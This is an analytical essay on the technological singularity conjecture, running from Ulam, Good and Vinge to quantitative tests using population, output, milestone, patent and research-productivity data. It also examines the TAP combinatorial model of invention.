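# Do advanced technological systems evolve rapidly in directions humans cannot anticipate?

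## What the conjecture claims and how to make it testable

The technological singularity is a supposed point beyond which human models of technological change fail. The idea dates from the 1950s and is part of a broader conjecture that sufficiently advanced technological systems, whether computer programs, industries or civilisations, develop ever faster and in directions that humans cannot anticipate. Its best-known statements come from the mathematicians John von Neumann, I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, who did not all mean the same thing.

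### From von Neumann to Vinge

Von Neumann's statement survives only at second hand. After he died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote a memorial article, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which people's lives could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam did not date the conversation or make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". He had also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, in a letter sent with the first draft, that the draft was "written in haste" (Ulam, 1957), so the exact wording is not very reliable. Just before this passage, Ulam described a different worry of von Neumann's, that people might lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things,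 which would be a change of direction but not necessarily a fast one.

Good proposed a mechanism for the idea. In an early version, Good (1962) predicted "an explosive development in science" once people could build a machine with the potential of a baby Newton, educate it and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the version that later writers quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and he expected it to transform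 society "in an unimaginable way" (quoted on organism.earth). His argument does not depend on that date, which turned out to be wrong.

Good put the limit of foresight at the point where humans stop designing the machines. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but about the later machines, which other machines would design, he asked only "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

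Vinge (1993) put these pieces together in *Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium in March 1993. He thought von Neumann had meant "normal progress", whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. The superhuman intelligence might be a computer, a network together with its users, a person closely coupled to a machine, or a biologically improved human. He expected rapid change by analogy with the difference between animals and humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He thought machines that ran such experiments at far higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

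Vinge also gave dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended. In the abstract of the symposium version, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. That deadline has passed, but the prediction is hard to score because people can have the means to do something without knowing it.

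In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the essay, and in his replies Vinge reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of his claim. He still leaned intuitively towards a strong form, that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but admitted that he had no decisive argument for it and that over the years he had come to find a more level-headed view more plausible.

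When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the singularity on the Extropians email list that September, Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Vinge's opinions about how soon and how fast were no longer part of the concept. The complaint is fair, and it shows that the word "singularity" had combined several separate claims.

### Four claims that can come apart

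The conjecture contains at least four claims:

1. Acceleration: the rate of change keeps rising.
2. Threshold: the rate goes up when a system passes some level of sophistication.
3. Unforeseen direction: nobody said beforehand which kinds of things, uses or behaviours would appear.
4. Unforeseeable direction: nobody could have worked this out from what people knew at the time.

Any of these claims can be true while the other three are false, as invented histories of the mobile phone can illustrate. In one, the price of a call halves in ten years, then in eight, then in six. No particular advance in the phones explains the acceleration, and people keep using them to call each other, as the makers expected. Only the acceleration claim is true in this history. In another, the price halves every ten years until phones contain a programmable chip, and every five years after that, so the rate rises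 once, at a threshold, and then stays constant.

The two examples for the claims about direction both assume that the price halves once every ten years throughout. In the first, phones turn into cameras. Nobody predicted this, although anyone who had looked at the falling size and price of image sensors could have, so the direction was unforeseen but foreseeable. In the second, the new use is a craze that starts from a chance event in one school, and a novelist happened to describe it years before. The novelist's description was a lucky guess. No evidence available at the time favoured that use over a hundred others, so the direction was unforeseeable even though someone had described it.

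If nobody could foresee a development, then nobody did, except by a lucky guess. But people can also fail to foresee things they could have foreseen. A long list of missed forecasts supports the claim that people did not foresee the direction of change. To show that they could not have, one also needs either an account of what was knowable at the time or an argument that this sort of prediction is impossible in principle.

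The historical statements differ in which of these claims they make. Ulam's sentence describes acceleration and a threshold but leaves open whether anyone could work out what lies past it. Good also describes acceleration and a threshold, and declines to guess the direction. Vinge's essay makes all four claims. His 1998 restatement keeps the threshold and a weaker form of unforeseeability but drops acceleration, so flat growth figures would not refute it.

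### Rate, direction and the shapes of growth

Rate is how fast a measured quantity such as cost, output or capability changes. Direction is which kinds of things, uses or behaviours appear. Stanisław Lem, the Polish novelist and essayist, was most interested in direction when he compared technological with biological evolution.

Speed and unpredictability can vary independently. Damien Sullivan, in the debate among Finney and colleagues, imagined human beings dissolving into a "soup of thinking abilities" while measured national product rose only modestly. Conversely, processors could get faster every year and still run the same payroll. Vinge's argument depends on this distinction, because he relied on the curve of hardware improvement, which he called "amazingly steady", to estimate when something would arrive whose behaviour he could not predict.

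Claims about rate also depend on the shape of the growth. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve starts out exponential and levels off at a limit. In the table, each quantity starts at 1, and the S-curve levels off at 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
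|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4.0 | infinite | 3.9 |
| 8 | 16 | – | 14 |
| 12 | 64 | – | 39 |
| 20 | 1,024 | – | 91 |

The exponential quantity grows each year in proportion to its size. The hyperbolic quantity grows in proportion to the square of its size, and at year *t* it equals 4/(4 − *t*). The S-curve quantity grows at the exponential rate multiplied by the share of its limit still unused, so its growth approaches zero as it nears the limit.

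The hyperbolic column follows an illustration by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Hanson quoted in the debate among Finney and colleagues. In it, computers as capable as human engineers take two years to double computer speeds. Running twice as fast, they make the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months, and six months later the speed is infinite. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant this to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible scenario.

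The three columns agree at year 2, so someone with measurements from only years 0 and 2 cannot tell them apart. Even at year 4, the exponential and the S-curve differ by only about 3 per cent. Early data on a fast-growing technology are therefore weak evidence about where it will end up.

"Speeding up" is also ambiguous. An exponential quantity adds more each year than the year before, yet its doubling time never changes. If acceleration means larger yearly additions, then a savings account at fixed interest accelerates. If it means shorter doubling times, exponential growth does not count, and the conjecture needs something closer to the hyperbolic column. An exponential curve has no special date at which anything runs away, although Vinge wrote in 1993 of "an exponential runaway". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that he took "singularity" from mathematics,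 for a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing need become infinite there. This also seems the right way to read a hyperbolic fit, because the formula must have stopped working by the date at which the curve reaches infinity, and it contains no information about what happens next.

### What a tester has to fix

The answer depends heavily on which system is being tested. Sullivan argued on the Extropians list that business firms already make things no single person can understand, and that by this standard the singularity has happened. Vinge expected it later, probably before 2030. Michael Lorrey, in the same Extropians debate among Finney and colleagues, described it as a horizon that recedes as people become more capable, so that it "is ALWAYS in the future" and nobody will ever reach it. No observation could count against Lorrey's version, because anything people come to understand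 is by definition no longer part of the singularity.

A threshold also can't be tested unless someone names the level of sophistication in advance, because otherwise no one can compare the rates before and after it. Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours, from a soft one lasting years, whose beginning and end people might dispute even afterwards. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was already under way, though without a single decisive tipping point.

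The choice of measure alone can determine the answer. Hanson pointed out that the growth rate of world output rose greatly over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that it then rose little further during a century in which computer speeds rose enormously. Hal Finney replied that economic growth might be the wrong measure, because laboratories could produce ideas faster than society can take them up. Hanson answered that this had long been true. There was also no agreed meaning of "fast". Hanson estimated that computer power, once it dominated the economy, might double output every two years, but he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

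Vinge gave a sharper example in a scenario where the singularity never comes. He supposed, without claiming it was true, that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power then adds the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so if power doubles every two years, effectiveness rises linearly. The same machines would show exponential growth when measured in operations per second, but no acceleration when measured by what the software gets done.

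To test whether a development was anticipated, we have to specify who must have predicted it and when. If one correct guess by anyone counts, people anticipated nearly everything, because so many of them make guesses, but they anticipated rather little if most specialists must have agreed. The date matters because an engineer who can describe next year's phone may have no idea what phones will be like in fifty years.

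The level of detail is the easiest of these choices to leave vague. Finney suggests that people might predict the broad features of superhuman minds while getting the details wrong, even if humans would understand such minds no better than insects understand humans, as is commonly said. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, and for its purposes that is a fairly successful model of human behaviour. Lice and cockroaches do well around people without knowing anything about human thought. This counts against the strong form of unknowability, but how reassuring it is depends on whether the broad features are the ones that matter, since avoiding large animals does not protect a butterfly from insecticide.

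A test of the conjecture should fix the level of detail in advance and compare advanced systems with simple ones at that level. A defender who can choose the level afterwards can always find something that forecasters missed. If they predicted that phones would have cameras, the defender can point out that they didn't predict people would photograph their lunch. Even the future of the electric kettle is unforeseen at a fine enough level of detail. A critic can bias the test the other way by counting "phones will get better" as a successful forecast. The comparison with simple systems is needed because the conjecture is only interesting if advanced systems surprise people more than kettles do.

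Vinge accepted some risk of being wrong. He wrote in 1993 that if machines could not take over the design work, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never come. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked for stricter commitments from each side in the argument over an intelligence explosion. Each should write down how much further improvement it expects from a given investment in improvement, and which such assumptions it thinks history has already refuted.

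Direction can be tested in a similar way. One could ask fifty phone engineers in January 2027 to list the ten activities that will take up most of people's time on their phones in 2032, and ask fifty makers of kitchen appliances the equivalent question about kitchens. If the phone engineers predict no worse than the appliance makers, that counts against the claim that more advanced systems take less foreseeable directions. If they do much worse, the direction of phones was less foreseen, but it may still have been foreseeable. To check, one could put the same question to a second group that has the same information but more time or better methods. If the second group succeeds where the first failed, the first group missed developments it could have foreseen.

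## Measuring whether change is speeding up

Researchers can test acceleration against historical records more directly than they can test the other three claims. They pick a quantity, collect its values over centuries and check whether its doubling time has shrunk. A 1960 study of world population is a good first case because it gave the date on which its curve would reach infinity, and that date has passed.

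### The population equation of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population, covering the time of Christ to 1958. They were interested in how communication affects growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete, so crowding slows population growth. People can form coalitions instead, and a larger coalition might protect its members better and so grow faster per head.

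In the resulting equation, a population of N people grows each year by a × N^(1 + 1/k), where a and k are constants estimated from the data. A very large k would mean exponential growth. If k is 1, the increase is proportional to N², and growth is hyperbolic. The solution is N = K/τ^k, where τ is the number of years left before N becomes infinite and K is another constant.

The best fit had K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.99 and a final date of 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The curve typically differed from the historical estimates by about 7 per cent. The margin on the date was too wide to justify naming a day, so Friday 13 November 2026 was a joke. Time reported in *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) that the lead author did not expect an infinite population. He wanted to draw attention to the trouble that accelerating growth would bring.

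The prediction for 2000 is 1.79 × 10¹¹ divided by 26.0, which is the 26.87 years left raised to the power 0.99. The table shows the same calculation for 1960 and 2020 and compares the results with rounded United Nations estimates. The last column is the yearly growth rate implied by the equation, k/τ.

| Year | Years left | Equation (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
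| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) gives a rounded version of the equation, with k equal to 1 and a different constant, about 2.15 × 10⁵. This constant works only if N is in millions. If N counted individual people, the equation would put the 1960 population at about 3,300.

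For three decades the equation's population figures were too low. Keyfitz (1977) wrote in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* that the population was passing 4 billion, when the equation gives about 3.7 billion. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says the population was still ahead of the equation in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says it fell behind in about 1993. The UN figures drop below the equation's at around the end of 1993, so the two accounts barely disagree.

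The growth rate had stopped matching the equation much earlier. The equation needs the rate to keep rising, but it peaked in the early 1960s, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom UA.News cited in *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). World population has since grown in roughly a straight line, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists in *The World’s Population Hasn’t Grown Exponentially for at Least Half a Century*. A straight line that starts above a rising curve can stay above it for decades. Someone who compared only the totals in 1990 would therefore have thought the equation still worked, even though a comparison of growth rates could have shown by about 1980 that the real rate was falling while the equation's kept rising.

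Population growth slowed because families chose to have fewer children after medicine, hygiene and better food supplies had let more of them survive, as the Hungarian news site Origo explained in *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026). Von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that a stable population would require roughly half the birth rate of 1960, and they wanted some kind of social control mechanism to achieve it. The birth rate is now slightly below half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK, although no such worldwide mechanism exists. Technology kept improving, but the gains no longer produced extra people. The forecast failed because that one link in the feedback loop broke, so its failure is only weak evidence about technological progress itself.

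Von Foerster and colleagues also argued that their date was reliable. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the equation and the evidence of his own time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the error shrinks largely because each ruler lived closer to the date, and these error estimates leave out the chance that the process itself will change. Extended back in time, the equation puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

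Later fits to longer records show less uniform growth. Yakovenko's *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that population at first grew exponentially, multiplying by about 2.7 every 2,080 years, and that hyperbolic growth began only around 1700. Yakovenko's talk abstract on the same subject, *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, gives 3,000 years, which suggests that the early data don't determine the number precisely. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) describe all 12,000 years with a single equation, of which exponential growth, the S-curve and the 1960 formula are limiting cases. An equation this flexible can describe each period afterwards, but someone using it in 1960 would still have had to know which kind of growth came next.

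### World output over the very long run

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) offers an economic explanation for the feedback loop. One person's invention can serve everybody, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, should improve its technology faster. Before modern times, better technology mostly increased the population rather than incomes. Together, these assumptions imply that a population's growth rate rises with its size. Kremer assembled population estimates from one million BCE to 1990 and found roughly that relation until the twentieth century, when rising incomes began to reduce births.

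He also used a natural experiment, in which rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. By about 1500, the Old World had the densest population and the most advanced technology, with the Americas next and Australia well behind. The people of Flinders Island had died out. This supports a link between population and invention without relying on the shape of a curve, though the comparison covers only five regions, which differed in much besides size.

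The main objection is that most population figures from before about 1700 are informed guesses. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) argues that we cannot tell from them whether the growth rate rose smoothly for millennia or stayed low and then jumped with the Industrial Revolution. Yakovenko's early period of exponential growth, followed by a change around 1700, fits the second account at least as well as the first.

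*Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) models economic growth as a series of such jumps. Hanson compiled estimates of world output over two million years, using population and even brain size as proxies in the earliest part, and fitted three modes of growth to them: hunting, farming and industry. He later gave their doubling times as about 250,000, 900 and 15 years. Growth within each mode is exponential, so the model supports the threshold claim more than continuous acceleration. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested a fourth mode within a century, with a doubling time of days. The evidence is weak because there are only two transitions to generalise from, and a model with several exponentials has enough adjustable constants to fit many different histories.

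David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) returns to smooth acceleration but adds random shocks that can carry over into later growth. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and its central projection reaches infinity in 2047. Output since the early 1970s has grown more slowly than the model predicts, and Roodman read the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as the natural resources that growth uses up. His result shows that rapid acceleration is compatible with the long record, but not that the feedback behind it still operates, which is the assumption that failed in the population equation.

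Even if growth did accelerate for millennia, faster brains or computers need not have been the cause. Hanson made this objection to Vinge in *Singularity* in 1998, noting that growth sped up for millennia while human brains stayed the same, then barely changed when computers became much faster.

Hal Finney answered on the Extropians list that computers might have to pass a threshold first. He said they still did only a small part of the world's thinking, but would do most of it within a few decades if the trend continued. If machines then had problem-solving methods as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might grow by a factor of thousands or millions.

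The record since then does not support the idea that growth rises with processor speed. Bellina and colleagues note that world output grew by about 3 per cent a year in 2019–2022. That is no faster than in the 1990s, even though computing power has increased enormously. These figures do not rule out Finney's threshold, because it implies that the years before it are uninformative, but he did not say how much of the world's thinking computers must do before growth responds.

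### The law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, claims that evolving systems generally accelerate. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and a 2001 essay, he called this the law of accelerating returns. Each advance, he argues, provides better tools for making the next one, so the rate of change tends to rise exponentially. Any single technology follows an S-curve, but people find a replacement as it approaches its limit. His main example is computing, where electromechanical machines gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, while the computation available for a thousand dollars kept increasing. He expected the singularity in about 2045.

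The computing record is good evidence of long exponential growth in one quantity, but it does not establish a law for technology in general. Passenger aircraft gained speed quickly until the 1960s and have since flown at about the same speed, because faster ones cost too much to run. A replacement technology took over in computing but not in passenger aviation, and the law gives no way to predict which will happen. Anyone testing it should choose the technologies before looking at their records, since a list of famous successes will always contain many that overcame their limits.

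Kurzweil also wrote that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure follows from an assumption that this rate doubles every decade. If the rate at the end of each decade is applied to the whole decade, the century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) years of progress, or a little over 20,000. Using the rate at the start of each decade halves the total. Nobody measured these years of progress in any unit, so the figure adds no evidence for the assumption.

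### Milestones from the Milky Way to the internet

Without a unit of progress, one can count important events. Bellina and colleagues analyse two lists of them. The 27 "canonical milestones", which come from Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, run from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. The physicist Alexander Panov's 20 "biological phase transitions" run from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc.

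The rate of change is then one divided by the gap between successive events. For the canonical list, the Industrial Revolution comes 125 years before modern physics, so the rate in that interval is 1/125, or 0.008 milestones a year. The gap before the final event is 45 years, a rate of 0.022. Bellina and colleagues give these curves for the rate in year *t*:

- Canonical milestones: 2.054/(2029 − *t*)
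- Biological phase transitions: 1.886/(2027 − *t*)

The first formula gives one milestone every 63 years in 1900, one every 14 years in 2000 and one every four or five years in 2020. It predicts two a year by 2028. Anyone defending the curve would therefore have to name several recent events as important as the invention of agriculture.

Critics such as the biologist P. Z. Myers have objected that people who make these lists count recent events more finely than old ones. The canonical list supports their objection. One entry covers the Cambrian explosion and the first vertebrates, plants and amphibians, which span more than a hundred million years. The last three entries cover less than a century and list modern physics, nuclear energy and the internet separately. Panov's final event is a political crisis, which seems a different kind of event from the origin of life. Kurzweil responded by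 combining fifteen lists from different authors and institutions, which showed the same trend. But every author looked back from roughly the same date, so they could share the same bias.

The bias alone produces a hyperbola. Suppose someone chooses events from 1,024, 512 and 256 years ago, and so on down to last year. Each gap is half the age of the event that opens it, so the rate of events doubles at every step. If rate and age are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the points fall exactly on a straight line, and the fitted singularity falls at the present. Both fitted formulas have a numerator close to 2, as a list of repeated halvings would. A chart of this type would have put the singularity close to the chart-maker's own time in any century. The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar point in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006).

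Changing the data or the method also moves the fitted date by decades:

| Series | Source | Fitted year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| World population, years 1–1958 | Von Foerster and colleagues | 2026 or 2027 |
| World population, since about 1700 | Yakovenko | 2030 |
| World population, 1000–2020 | Bellina and colleagues | 2084 |
| World output, 700–2018 | Bellina and colleagues | 2048 |
| World output, 10,000 BCE–2019 | Roodman | 2047 |
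| Canonical milestones | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 |
| Biological phase transitions | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 |

The population fit gives a date of 2084 with a stated error of only 0.6 years, yet the United Nations expects population to peak that year, at 10.3 billion, according to Origo. The small error measures how precisely the data determine the curve, assuming that a hyperbola is the right one.

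The date of 2058 probably also rests on a mistake. Bellina and colleagues count the ages of the canonical milestones back from 2020, which puts the sequencing of the human genome in 2015 and the transistor around 1970. The ages make sense if counted from 2000, which would move the singularity to about 2038. When the researchers advance their model one event at a time, it produces no infinity. It gives milestones in about 2045 and 2065 and continues past the supposed singularity, although they call the 2065 date pure speculation.

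Another count of inventions led to the opposite conclusion. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005) took more than 7,000 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. On this measure, innovation peaked in 1873. But dividing by population measures how inventive people are on average, rather than how fast technology is changing. Historians may also favour older inventions, whose importance is already clear. Because the result depends so much on who chose the inventions and on dividing by population, it is poor evidence for either acceleration or decline.

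### Patents and the cost of new ideas

Patent offices record inventions as they arrive, so hindsight affects the count less. Bellina and colleagues studied United States patents from 1800 to 2020. The total rose very rapidly until about 1860 and exponentially afterwards, with no sign of the shrinking doubling time that the conjecture requires. The number of distinct technology codes used to classify patents rose linearly until 1980. By 2020 there were 160,586 codes, and the fitted model implies about 821 new patents for each new code.

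The codes are a rough measure of direction, since a new one usually means that examiners have found something the old classes did not cover. By this measure, new kinds of technology appeared at a steady rate while combinations of existing kinds multiplied. The three researchers explain this pattern with a model of invention by combination. But patent counts also depend on law and business strategy. For example, a company may file twenty patents on one device to keep competitors out. The counts also give a patent on a new drug the same weight as one on a slightly better bottle cap.

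A technology can also improve at a steady rate only because more people are working on it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. The density of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers, so research productivity fell by the same factor. The paper also found falling research productivity in medicine and in work to raise crop yields. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so research effort had to double in that time to keep growth constant.

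This definition of productivity counts a given percentage gain the same whatever the starting level. A researcher today adds far more transistors to a chip than one did in 1971, so productivity measured in transistors added would have risen sharply. Percentage gains are still the right measure for the conjecture, because acceleration in the strict sense means a shorter doubling time. The estimate for the whole economy is less reliable than the one for chips because it uses total factor productivity, the part of output growth that labour and capital do not explain, which can change for reasons unrelated to research.

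The figures weaken the idea that technology speeds up simply by building on itself. Chips improved at a steady rate because companies kept hiring. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of runaway machine intelligence rest on undersupported growth assumptions. One such assumption is that constant effort brings constant percentage gains, which is hard to defend when research productivity is falling. If machines could take over the research, effort might grow much faster than the supply of trained people ever did, and past hiring figures would help little in predicting the result.

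Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, looked for a decline in research that replaces earlier work. They studied 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents with an index that runs from −1 to 1. The index scores a paper, A, using the later papers that cite A or any of its references. Each later paper counts as 1 if it cites A but none of its references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. A's score is the average. If three papers cite A but none of its references, one cites both and one cites only the references, A scores (3 − 1)/5, or 0.4. A high score suggests that A replaced the earlier work in its field. Between 1945 and 2010 the average for papers fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field, and between 1980 and 2010 the average for patents fell by roughly 80 to 90 per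 cent.

Some of this decline comes from gaps in the records. Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that a paper with no recorded references gets the maximum score once anyone cites it, because no later paper can cite both it and its references. Such records are more common for older papers, often because the database has lost the reference list. When Holst and colleagues removed them, most of the decline disappeared. Alexander Petersen and colleagues raised the separate problem that modern papers have longer reference lists, which makes later papers more likely to cite both a given paper and one of its references. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a decline remains after they allow for papers without references, so its size is still in dispute.

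The original study also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant for decades while the total number grew. If that is right, average disruptiveness fell mostly because the amount of ordinary work grew, and major breakthroughs have kept arriving at about the same rate.

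## Why invention might speed up by combining what exists

Growth records can show that technology sped up, but not why. One explanation is that people build new things out of existing ones, so every invention can become part of later ones. Because a few new parts allow many new combinations, progress could accelerate even if inventors never became cleverer or more numerous.

### The adjacent possible

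The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) gives the aeroplane as an example of a combination. Once gliders and internal combustion engines existed, a powered aeroplane was one step away. A jet airliner was further away because it needed parts nobody had made yet. Existing things make the next step possible but don't force anyone to take it, and each step changes which steps are possible afterwards. *Is There a Fourth Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (Kauffman, 2022) applies the concept to molecules, species, tools and ideas.

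### The TAP equation

Kauffman and others turned this idea into the TAP equation, named after the theory of the adjacent possible. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, give a version that amounts to this:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ(1 − μ) + α₂*C*₂ + α₃*C*₃ + …

- *M*ₜ is the number of different items at step *t*, and μ is the share of them that disappears at each step through extinction or obsolescence. *M*ₜ(1 − μ) is therefore the number that survive.
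- *C*₂ is the number of different pairs among the existing items, *C*₃ the number of triples, and so on up to the one combination that uses everything.
- α₂ is the share of pairs that produce a new item, α₃ the share of triples, and so on. These shares usually shrink, because more parts are harder to fit together.

In the simplest case, nothing disappears and every combination works. Two items form one pair, for a total of three items. Those three form three pairs and one triple, for a total of seven. Those seven form 120 combinations, for a total of 127. The next step gives about 10³⁸ items, and the one after that gives a number too long to write out.

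This sequence counts some items more than once, because the original pair produces its item again at every step. When Cortês and colleagues removed the duplicates, they got 2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10¹⁷, which grows almost as explosively.

Most real combinations fail. The table shows some of the simulations that Cortês and colleagues ran with lower success rates and no losses. They treated growth as having exploded once the count passed ten billion.

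| Success rate | Starting items | Steps until the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 combination in 100 works | 2 | 85 |
| 1 combination in 10,000 works | 2 | 7,800 |
| 1 combination in 10,000 works | 10 | 20 |
| Each extra part divides the rate by 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Each extra part divides the rate by 100 | 2 | 144 |
| Each extra part divides the rate by 1,000 | 2 | 1,392 |
| Each extra part divides the rate by 1,000 | 10 | 216 |

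A low success rate produces a long plateau but doesn't prevent the explosion that follows. When all combinations have the same chance of working, each new item at least doubles the number of combinations, because every old combination can now occur with or without it. The wait for the next item is therefore at most half as long as the previous wait, whatever the success rate. If one combination in 10,000 works, two starting items take at most 10,000 steps to produce a third, the fourth takes at most 5,000 more, and so on, so the total can't exceed 20,000 steps.

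Losses can stop the explosion, and the model has almost no middle ground between exploding and dying out. With two items and a success rate of 1 in 100, combination adds 0.01 items per step. If 1 per cent of items disappear at each step, the system loses 0.02 items per step and dies out. If only 0.1 per cent disappear, it explodes after 94 steps instead of 85. The dividing line is 0.5 per cent, and even at 0.4999 per cent the system explodes after 686 steps.

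None of these runs reaches infinity, because each step adds a finite number of items. The equation can reach infinity if it is rewritten for continuous time, because the doubling time can then shrink without limit. In the continuous formula given by Bellina and colleagues, two items become infinitely many after about 0.36 of a step if every combination works, before the step-by-step version has made anything. Inventions take time to design and build, so the step-by-step version seems more realistic, and a singularity date taken from the continuous version is an artefact of treating time as continuous. But nobody could make 10³⁸ kinds of thing either, so something missing from the equation must eventually slow the growth.

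### A jump with almost no warning

Recent technology has mostly grown steadily rather than staying on a long plateau, so Cortês and colleagues also studied a "two-scale" version, in which people improve single items as well as combine them. For example, a toymaker can redesign a spinning top to fix a fault in the previous model. Similarly, dogs evolve through mutation and breeding with other dogs, not by merging their genomes with those of plants they eat.

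In their example, improvement of single items adds 1 per cent per step, and one combination in a million succeeds. Starting from two items, the equation gives these values:

| Step | Items | Growth per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 180 | 12 | 1.0% |
| 200 | 15 | 1.2% |
| 210 | 17 | 1.9% |
| 220 | more than ten billion | – |

Growth was almost perfectly exponential for the first 180 steps, but someone extrapolating the trend from there would have been badly wrong 40 steps later. The rise in the growth rate to 1.2 per cent at step 200 could in principle have served as a warning, but real growth rates vary by more than that from year to year. Recording how each item came about would not have helped much either, because by step 180 combinations had contributed less than a tenth of one item.

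Cortês and colleagues conclude that it is essentially impossible to predict when the explosion will come until it is under way. This is true for someone who has only the curve, but anyone who knew both rates could calculate the date, as they do when they estimate that it comes at about step 210. The success rate of combinations is hard to infer from the data because it has almost no effect on them until it is too late for a prediction to be useful.

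If technology works like this, a jump could follow even a long steady trend. The trend itself would not be evidence that a jump is coming, since ordinary exponential growth of 1 per cent would produce nearly the same figures up to step 200. But the example shows how a threshold could exist without any change in the underlying process, as Finney's argument about computers requires.

### Fitting the model to output and patents

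Koppl and colleagues used a version of the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their 2018 model, people modify single goods or combine up to four, and world output depends on the number of kinds of goods, the amount of capital and the population. The simulated output stays low for centuries and then shoots up, as real output did between AD 1 and 2015. They argue that tinkering alone made a takeoff inevitable, so no special cause, such as English institutions or Calvinism, is needed. Rulers who seized inventors' property would have lowered the success rate and delayed the takeoff, but not prevented it.

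The match with history is weaker evidence than it looks. The model has nine parameters, several of them chosen to match the output data, and the paper shows the fit on graphs without measuring its error. Changing the success rate could move the takeoff to almost any century, so its correct timing does not confirm the model. The claim of inevitability also depends on losses staying small, since the equation allows systems to die out.

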